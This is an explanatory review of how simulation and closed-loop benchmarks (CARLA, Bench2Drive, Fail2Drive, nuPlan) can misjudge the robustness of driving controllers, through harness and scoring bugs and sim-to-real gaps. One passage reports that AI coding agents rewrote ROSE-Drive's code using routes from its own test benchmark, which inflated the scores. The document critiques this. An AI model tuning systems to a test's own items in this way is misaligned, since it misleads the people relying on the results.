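A simulated test can give different results when repeated without changes. The simulator, sensors and controller often run as separate programs, and a message that arrives one frame later can change a steering command. In closed loop, this small difference then grows. Wang and colleagues reported that the same model's driving score on one CARLA benchmark can vary by about 5 points from run to run.

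This variation is separate from the reality gap, because real drives vary as well. The modular model car failed four of eight identical runs at the bend. If a car fails with probability $p$ both in simulation and in reality, and a tester runs each test once, the two results disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p).$$

Suppose a controller fails a test condition with the same probability $p$ in simulation and on the real vehicle. If the condition is run once in each, the two results will disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 9.5% for $p = 5\%$, 32% for $p = 20\%$ and 50% for $p = 50\%$. Stocco and colleagues ran each condition once in each environment, so chance explains some of the 42% disagreement they found.

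Chance probably does not explain the whole gap between simulated and real laps. Random variation would make the real lap worse about as often as the simulated one, but the split was 76 to 44 with corruptions and 16 to 0 with the attack. If the pairs were independent, splits at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 200 experiments for the corruptions and once in 30,000 for the attack. The pairs are not fully independent, since many involve the same network and corruption at different severities, but a systematic gap remains the best explanation.

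Testers can try to detect errors in a simulator's model of the camera or tyres by using a second simulator. Repeating runs in the same simulator cannot correct these errors. Simulators can give different results for the same driving system, and Stocco and colleagues cite an earlier study that found low agreement between two simulators.

A second simulator helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a real car has 100 failures and each of two simulators misses 20 of them. If their errors are independent, both simulators miss only about four of the same failures. A tester who investigates every failure that appears in either simulator would find about 96, while one who accepts only failures that appear in both would find about 64. If both simulators share the same flawed camera model, they may miss the same 20, and a tester could wrongly take their agreement as evidence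 that the car is safe in those cases.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators accept simulated results as evidence if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is credible for that purpose. The United Nations guidelines on new assessment and test methods for automated driving (NATM) recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones, according to the mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues. A manufacturer that uses the simulator outside the scenarios it compared should justify the extrapolation. The guidelines do not bind manufacturers by themselves.

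The European Union put similar principles into law in 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles. As adopted, the regulation requires evidence about what the simulation tools can do, how accurately they reproduce measured data and whether their data and algorithms are sound. It also covers the users' skills and how well the tools suit the system being approved.

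Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for consumers, also combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. Its virtual-testing protocol allows idealised perception, in which the controller does not have to interpret realistic sensor data, so a good result is little evidence of how the controller would cope with fog or an attack on the cameras.

None of this gives a general figure for how accurate a simulator must be. Lambertenghi and colleagues still treat that as an open question, and an industry project on measuring simulation quality had not released a standard by October 2026.

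In robustness testing, the hardest step to justify is extrapolating beyond the conditions in which the simulator was compared with a real vehicle. A manufacturer might show that simulated and real cars brake alike on a dry road in daylight. That supports a simulated braking test in similar conditions, but not one with an adversarial pattern on a sign, because the comparison didn't cover how the simulator renders the pattern or how the network responds to it.

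### Can a simulator still rank controllers?

Developers often defend simulation by arguing that they need to know only which of two controllers is better. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the real failure rates of controllers A and B, and let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be the errors that the simulator adds to each. The simulated difference is then

$$(p_A - p_B) + (b_A - b_B).$$

If the simulator adds the same error to both controllers' failure rates, the errors cancel and the difference between the rates is correct. *Sim2Val* relies on a similar cancellation when it combines simulated drives with real ones. If the errors differ by more than the real failure rates do, the worse controller can appear better in simulation.

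Stocco and colleagues' results give the defence some support. The table shows each network's average failure score on a scale from 0 (no failures) to 15 (the car left the track for good in the first section of every lap).

| Network | Corruptions, simulation → real | Attack, simulation → real |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 6.0 → 8.2 | 15.0 → 15.0 |
| Chauffeur | 6.9 → 8.9 | 5.1 → 0.0 |
| Epoch | 9.2 → 9.4 | 13.8 → 8.1 |

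The networks ranked in the same order in simulation and on the track, although their scores changed. In both settings, DAVE-2 was the most robust to corruptions and the least robust to the attack. With only three networks, though, two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six.

The ranking of disturbances was less stable. Noise caused the second-highest share of unrecovered failures in simulation but only the fourth-highest on the real track, behind blur and changes in light. Using the simulator to decide which of these problems to fix first would therefore have given the wrong order.

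Weaknesses found in simulation do not always appear on a real vehicle. In the experiment with obstacles at a bend, the end-to-end model failed every run in simulation but none in reality, while the modular system failed no runs in simulation but half of them in reality. Simulation overestimated the first controller's failures and underestimated the second's because one depended on camera images and the other on a depth sensor.

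The defence is therefore strongest when comparing two versions of the same controller that use the same sensors and similar training data. It is weaker if the developers trained only one version on images from the simulator, because that version would have an advantage in simulation that it would lose on the road.

A limited number of physical tests can check the ranking. If two controllers have true failure rates of 10% and 30%, a tester needs 60 to 70 drives with each to detect the difference reliably. In a scenario where the rates are 20% and 80%, about ten drives with each are enough. The simulator can help find scenarios with such large differences, but some physical tests should also cover cases where it shows no difference. In the unfamiliar room, both model-car controllers completed every simulated run, and only the tests with real images showed that one could not drive there.

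## How far does the benchmark itself decide which controller looks safe?

Even in a perfect simulator, two benchmarks could rank the same controllers differently. A benchmark supplies the routes, the evaluation harness, the scoring formula and sometimes the training data. Bench2Drive, by Jia and colleagues, supplies all four and has become the dominant closed-loop test for end-to-end models.

Bench2Drive has 220 routes, each about 150 metres long. Each route contains one of 44 scenario types, such as a cut-in or a parked car that blocks the lane, and each type appears on five routes with different weather and towns. The training set covers the same 44 types, with 13,638 clips and 2 million frames. Think2Drive, a planner that gets the true state of the world from the simulator, drove the car in these clips. A shared training set makes algorithms easier to compare, but it also means that controllers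 were trained on every scenario type in the test.

Besides the driving score and success rate, Bench2Drive reports a comfort score and an efficiency score, which compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic. It also gives separate success rates for five skills, including merging, overtaking and emergency braking.

Bench2Drive uses short routes because penalties multiply within a route. When Jia and colleagues designed it, entries scored below 10 out of 100 on the CARLA Leaderboard's routes of 7 to 10 kilometres. Each red light a car runs multiplies its score for that route by 0.7, so a car that completes 90% of a long route scores 90 if it runs no red lights, 63 if it runs one and 44.1 if it runs two. On Bench2Drive, running one red light lowers the score on only one of 220 routes.

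### When the harness does the steering

In an October 2026 audit, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller, which turns a model's waypoints into steering, often ignores them. The controller calculates the angle to a point about 4 metres ahead on the model's path and the angle to the next target point on the route. It steers by the route angle if that angle is smaller or the car is tracking its path badly. This rule is meant to reduce noise on straight roads, but in some scenarios it replaced the model's steering in more than half of the frames.

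Suppose a model plans to swerve around a parked car, and its path passes through a point 4 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the left, at an angle of about 21°. The route's target point is straight ahead, at 0°, so the harness steers towards the parked car. If a bad model plans the same swerve on an empty road, the harness keeps the car in its lane. The rule can therefore make a good model crash or hide a bad model's mistakes.

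Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched the rule off and reran two models on Dev10, a set of ten Bench2Drive routes. For comparison, they tested a car that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the target point. The table gives driving scores, with success rates in brackets.

| Controller | Default harness | Model does its own steering | Target points also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
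| UniAD | 53.4 (30%) | 19.8 (0%) | 26.1 (10%) |
| VAD | 52.4 (30%) | 52.5 (30%) | 59.3 (30%) |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.6 (20%) | – | – |

Under the default harness, the car without sensors came within five points of both models. Most of UniAD's score depended on the harness, while VAD's did not. Ten routes are a small sample, but one or two unlucky drives can't explain UniAD's average loss of 34 points. A route can lose at most 100 points, so at least four of the ten must have got worse.

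Of the eight models that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined, only UniAD and VAD pass their waypoints to the default controller, so the fault cannot explain the differences among the newer models at the top of the benchmark.

A controller can fairly include a rule that corrects its network. TCP and NEAT have GPS rules that block steering attacks, and because these rules are part of the agents, they apply in any test. The Bench2Drive rule, however, is part of the test harness. A steering attack on UniAD could look harmless there because the harness had discarded the attacked output, and the same attack might succeed with a different harness.

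### Target points unlike those in training

The harness also sets the target point that the model drives towards. During training, this point was almost always 4 to 7 metres ahead of the car, with a median of 4.9 metres. In the test, the median was 16.6 metres for VAD and 64.6 metres for UniAD.

The difference comes from how the software reads the route. CARLA places a point about every metre along the route, but the test software keeps only a few of them. When the car reaches one, its target jumps ahead by tens of metres. Each point also carries a command such as "turn right", so the command can change at the wrong moment. A car may be told "turn right" too early, begin to turn, and then be told "straight on" in the middle of the junction. The training data has no examples of what to do in that position.

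Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected this by choosing the first point on the full route that is more than 4.06 metres away. Both models improved by six or seven points, but this is weak evidence because the test used ten routes, and one extra completed route could account for most of the gain. The correction is also incomplete for VAD, whose target was behind the car in 12.7% of frames.

With both corrections, UniAD scores 37.6 on all 220 routes and VAD scores 46.2. The earlier published scores were 45.8 for UniAD and 42.4 for VAD, so the corrected harness reverses their order.

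The benchmark's public change log records other changes that affected scores. In July 2024, Jia and colleagues acknowledged that the test code for UniAD and VAD had the wrong position settings for the rear camera, although the training code was correct. In August they fixed this, removed a penalty for slow driving, doubled the time limit and began to re-test all the models. Their scoring script also gives zero to any route without a result. CARLA crashes often, so a tester who doesn't rerun the missing routes will underestimate the controller.

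### A comfort score for standing still

Bench2Drive's comfort score divides each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if the car's acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits based on human driving. But the code contains several errors. It uses a rate of ten measurements per second when CARLA records twenty, which doubles the calculated jerk. It also compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which makes the rates 57 times too high.

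As a result, the car fails almost every segment in which it moves and passes every segment in which it stands still. A car that drives for 20 seconds and then blocks the road for 60 can score about 75%, while one that drives smoothly to its destination in 40 seconds can score close to zero.

Across the eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time spent standing still. UniAD and VAD stood still almost half the time and had the two highest comfort scores. Fixing the code lowered the correlation only to 0.66, because each second at a standstill still counted as comfortable. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 equal stretches of road instead of seconds, so that standing still added nothing to the score. This cut the correlation to 0.06 and changed the ranking completely, with ORION rising from seventh place to first and SimLingo dropping from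 third to last.

The near-zero correlation shows that the correction removed the credit for standing still, but not that the new score measures comfort well. Models that drive faster now tend to score lower for comfort, as expected, which is better evidence that the score works, though eight models are too few to be sure.

Although comfort is not safety, this error matters for robustness tests because an attack that freezes a car would raise its original comfort score. A tester could then mistake a successful attack for a smoother ride.

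### Changing one thing on a familiar route

Even with a corrected harness, controllers will have trained on all 44 scenario types. The 220 test routes are also public, so developers can tune a controller on them. Jia and colleagues recommend using Dev10 during development to avoid overfitting to the full set, but Dev10's ten routes are part of that set.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) introduced a CARLA benchmark with 17 new scenario types and 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contains an ordinary CARLA scenario. The other has the same location, road layout and traffic but changes one feature, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal or parking a car at an unusual angle.

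Pairing separates the effect of the change from the difficulty of the route. Suppose that a controller passes 80% of its old test routes and 50% of a new set with unfamiliar obstacles. The obstacles may have caused the drop, but the new routes may also have narrower roads or heavier traffic. With pairs, the tester can calculate

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\big[S(x_i,\text{ordinary}) - S(x_i,\text{changed})\big],$$

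where $x_i$ is the location and traffic of pair $i$, and $S$ is 1 if the car succeeds and 0 if it fails. Because $x_i$ is the same in both terms, a narrow road makes both drives harder and cannot by itself produce a gap. Chance can still make a single pair differ, so Gerstenecker and colleagues ran every model with three random seeds. A pair also cannot show which property of a new object caused the failure, since an animal differs from a pedestrian in shape, size and colour.

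All seven learned models did worse on the changed routes:

| Model | Success rate, ordinary routes | Success rate, changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| ORION | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
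| **Average** | **63.0%** | **48.0%** | **22.8%** |

The average drop of 22.8% is relative to each model's own starting point, while the average success rate fell by 15 percentage points. ORION had the smallest drop, but three other sensor-based models completed more of the changed routes. PlanT 2.0 was the best of the seven on ordinary routes but fell behind TransFuser++ on changed ones.

Performance on Bench2Drive does not reliably predict performance on the changed routes. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network to SimLingo that determines when the model should write out its reasoning. The resulting model has a higher driving score on Bench2Drive than BevAD, another camera-based model (90.6 against 88.1), but completes only 59.0% of the changed routes, compared with 68.7% for BevAD.

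### Which changes made the models fail?

Gerstenecker and colleagues grouped the changes by what the car has to do, and compared the four models that did best on ordinary routes. They measured performance by the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, which is low if either is low. This fell by 53.6% on average where the car needed new behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road, by 33.6% where it had to steer around something unfamiliar, and by 7.2% where it had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. The models did best when the right response was to ignore the change, such as roadworks in the next lane.

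SimLingo's score dropped from 98.5 to 19.7 when a group of pedestrians was walking along its lane, and it hit them in 87% of runs. The model slowed down, but its written explanations often mentioned a nonexistent car or cyclist. It had apparently learned to follow vehicles but not people.

The most extreme scenario was a large wall across the road, which on four of five routes showed a full-size picture of a road. Each of the four models' harmonic mean fell from about 100 to 0, which means that no run succeeded. In one run, SimLingo planned a path along the pictured road and correctly identified a vehicle in the picture. But the picture cannot be the only cause of the failures, because every run on the fifth route failed too, and the wall there did not show a road. TransFuser++ also has lidar, which measures the distance to a surface whatever is printed on it, and PlanT 2.0 does not use camera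 images.

Other pairs show how narrow the learned cues can be. TransFuser++ scored only 33 at ordinary roadworks, and 0 when the main warning sign was missing. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were removed but the sign remained. An open-loop test had already shown this dependence on cones, and the closed-loop result confirms that it causes failures when the controller is driving.

To check that the routes are solvable, the team extended PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that receives the true positions of all objects. It completed 97.0% of the ordinary routes and 95.3% of the changed ones, so a car can physically avoid nearly all the failures. A camera might still not detect every danger in time, and the picture of a road may be hard even for a good camera-based driver. The small drop is not evidence that rule-based drivers generalise better, because the team wrote new rules for these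 scenarios.

### Developing a system on its own test

By November 2026, the gap between ordinary and changed routes had apparently shrunk. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left existing driving models unchanged and added software around them. A small language model identifies the situation, programmed skills handle tasks such as merging or passing an obstacle, and a safety filter can apply the brakes.

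ROSE-Drive scores 97.7 on Bench2Drive with the driving model AutoMoT, slightly above the 97.0 of PDM-Lite, which is given the true positions. The benchmark therefore has little room left to separate the best systems. On Fail2Drive, ROSE-Drive scores between 87.3 and 90.3 with three different driving models, averaged over ordinary and changed routes. On the changed routes alone, it scores 85.4 to 88.9, compared with 69.9 to 81.9 for the same models without ROSE-Drive.

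However, the developers used the benchmarks to improve the system. AI coding agents studied records of its drives and rewrote the skills and the rules that coordinate them. They did this in three stages:

1. Stage 1 used the original Bench2Drive routes.
2. Stage 2 used a newer set of 220 Bench2Drive routes with the same 44 scenario types, along with some CARLA training routes.
3. Stage 3 used Fail2Drive, including 68 of its 200 routes.

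Fail2Drive's rules forbid training or fine-tuning models on its routes, scenario definitions or objects. ROSE-Drive's neural networks kept the same weights throughout, so its developers may have followed the wording of the rules. But rewriting the surrounding code to fix failures on the test has much the same effect as training on it.

Huang and colleagues also report the stage 2 system's results from before they used Fail2Drive for development, which are the fairest to compare with other Fail2Drive results. The last two rows come from Longest6, a set of 36 long CARLA routes that the developers never used to revise the system.

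| Test and driving model | Model alone | Stage 2, before development on Fail2Drive | Stage 3, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, AutoMoT: driving score | 74.8 | 81.3 | 87.4 |
| Fail2Drive, AutoMoT: success rate | 64.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| Fail2Drive, SimLingo: driving score | 77.2 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| Fail2Drive, SimLingo: success rate | 67.2% | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| Longest6, AutoMoT: driving score | 25 | 44 | 52 |
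| Longest6, SimLingo: driving score | 22 | 39 | 47 |

For AutoMoT, about half of the gain in driving score on Fail2Drive and almost three quarters of the gain in success rate came before any development on that benchmark. For SimLingo, the shares were about one third and one half, respectively. A system new to Fail2Drive would therefore score about 81, not 87. Even the 81 partly reflects performance on familiar scenarios, because half of the routes are ordinary CARLA scenarios. ROSE-Drive also added a lidar-based perception module to SimLingo, so not all of SimLingo's improvement comes from better use of the same information.

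On routes left out of development, AutoMoT's driving score rose clearly on Fail2Drive but barely on the original Bench2Drive routes. On Bench2Drive, it rose from 76.3 to 97.4 on the 82 development routes but only from 97.6 to 97.9 on the other 138, where the success rate did not change. The developers had deliberately chosen difficult routes to work on, so the others left almost no room for improvement. On Fail2Drive, the score on the 132 routes left out rose from 79.5 to 91.8. This shows that the new code works in other places and layouts, but it is weaker evidence about new kinds of situation, because the developers had already worked on scenarios from the same benchmark.

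The Longest6 results are the best evidence that ROSE-Drive learned more than how to pass Fail2Drive. Both models scored eight points higher on Longest6 after the work on Fail2Drive. But Longest6 mostly tests basic driving skills, so it doesn't measure how the system would handle a new scenario type beyond the seventeen in Fail2Drive.

### New cities and imprecise steering

Reuse of familiar conditions extends beyond CARLA to nuPlan, where planners usually train and test on traffic from the same four cities. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) tested five planners, without retraining them, on 1,182 scenes from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco. The scenes come from drone recordings and contain far more pedestrians and cyclists than ordinary nuPlan scenes. All the planners receive the true positions of other road users.

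In a separate test, the team added errors to the planners' acceleration and steering commands to see whether the car could recover. The table shows results with replayed traffic. Progress is the distance covered as a share of the human driver's. The last column shows results under the strongest slowly changing errors.

| Planner | Score, familiar cities | Score, new cities | No at-fault collision, new cities | Progress, new cities | Score, familiar cities with command errors |
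|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.9 | 72.6 | 89.3% | 83.3% | 87.1 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 48.1 | 89.3% | 50.2% | 70.5 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 37.5 | 78.9% | 48.7% | 52.9 |
| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 92.9 | 36.7 | 89.0% | 39.1% | 63.4 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 34.0 | 86.0% | 36.2% | 42.7 |

In familiar cities, the top four planners score within four points of each other. In new cities, CaRL leads by more than 24 points. But CaRL and PDM-Closed caused collisions in the same share of scenes, about 11%. CaRL leads mainly because it makes more progress, which is useful in a car but does not show that CaRL is safer. When the surrounding vehicles could react, CaRL still had the highest score (70.3), but it caused collisions in 15.6% of scenes, compared with 9.9% for PDM-Closed.

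Canevaro and colleagues suggest that CaRL does well because reinforcement learning makes it practise recovering from unusual positions. That is plausible, but they tested only one planner trained with reinforcement learning. CaRL's training reward also resembles nuPlan's scoring formula, which may explain part of its lead.

The team relaxed several scoring limits for the new cities. For example, a car could stray 3 metres outside the drivable area before failing, instead of 0.3 metres. A replay of the human drivers scored only about 65 under the original limits, compared with about 90 under the new ones. The original limits needed adjusting because they penalised competent human driving, but the relaxed limits also leave some real mistakes by the planners unpenalised. The planners' performance therefore probably drops more in the new cities than the table suggests.

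The recovery test compared command errors that were independent at every step with errors that persisted for about half a second. Under the strongest independent errors, Diffusion Planner scored 63.4 and PlanTF 52.0, about ten points more than under the persistent ones. The persistent errors did more damage although they were smaller. Their long-run standard deviation is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\theta}} = \frac{\sigma}{2} \quad \text{for } \theta = 2 \text{ per second},$$

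where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the independent errors and $\theta$ sets how quickly the persistent errors fade. Diffusion Planner drifted out of its lane over several seconds and into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed near the centre. The ordinary benchmark, in which the car receives exactly the commands the planner intended, would not have revealed this difference.

### How scoring can reverse a ranking

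Two controllers can swap ranks between benchmarks even if their driving stays the same. Suppose both face the same ten scenarios. Controller A finishes all ten but runs a red light in four. Controller B never breaks a rule but stops permanently halfway through three. One benchmark runs the scenarios as ten separate short routes. Another joins them into one long route, on which B gets stuck in the fourth scenario.

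| Measure | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten short routes, average driving score | **88** | 85 |
| Ten short routes, success rate | 60% | **70%** |
| One long route, driving score with version 2.0 penalties | 24 | **35** |
| One long route, driving score with version 2.1 penalties | **38** | 35 |

On the short routes, A scores $(6 \times 100 + 4 \times 70)/10 = 88$, because each red light lowers the score only on the route where it occurs. On the long route, the older rules multiply the four penalties together, so A scores $100 \times 0.7^4 \approx 24$. The newer formula gives $100/(1 + 4 \times 0.4) \approx 38$. B completes three and a half of the ten scenarios on the long route, so it scores 35 under either version.

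The number of runs also matters. If the three scenarios that stop B vary at random, its score on the long route can range from 5 to 75. Under the older rules, B would beat A in 47% of single runs, so one run would be almost useless for judging which controller is better. On the short routes, B would score 85 in every run.

Published results contain similar reversals. HiP-AD, which uses six cameras, outscores TransFuser++ on Bench2Drive (driving scores of 86.8 and 84.2). On the long routes of Longest6, Ling and colleagues report that HiP-AD scores 7 and TransFuser++ scores 23. Route length is probably not the only reason, because Longest6 still penalizes slow driving and the two models learned from different expert drivers.

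New routes can also change which controller ranks higher, even when the scenario types stay the same. AutoMoT outscores SimLingo on the original Bench2Drive routes (89.7 to 85.1), but SimLingo leads on a newer set with the same 44 scenario types (86.6 to 84.3). The scores come from different teams' runs, so some of the change may be due to chance.

Differences between runs of the same model are often as large as the gaps between leading models. SimLingo's success rate has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points across repeated runs. AutoMoT's driving score on the original routes is 87.3 in Ling and colleagues' comparison but 89.7 in Huang and colleagues' own test, and it ranks ahead of BevAD only on the higher score.

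How scores are averaged can change which controller ranks higher, even if the drives and penalties stay the same. In the new cities of *Shift & Drift*, Diffusion Planner scores slightly higher than PLUTO with replayed traffic, 37.5 to 36.7. But 490 of the 1,182 scenes are from Sindelfingen, the only one of the five cities where Diffusion Planner does better (49.2 to 11.9). If every city counts equally, PLUTO leads by 46.9 to 33.1.
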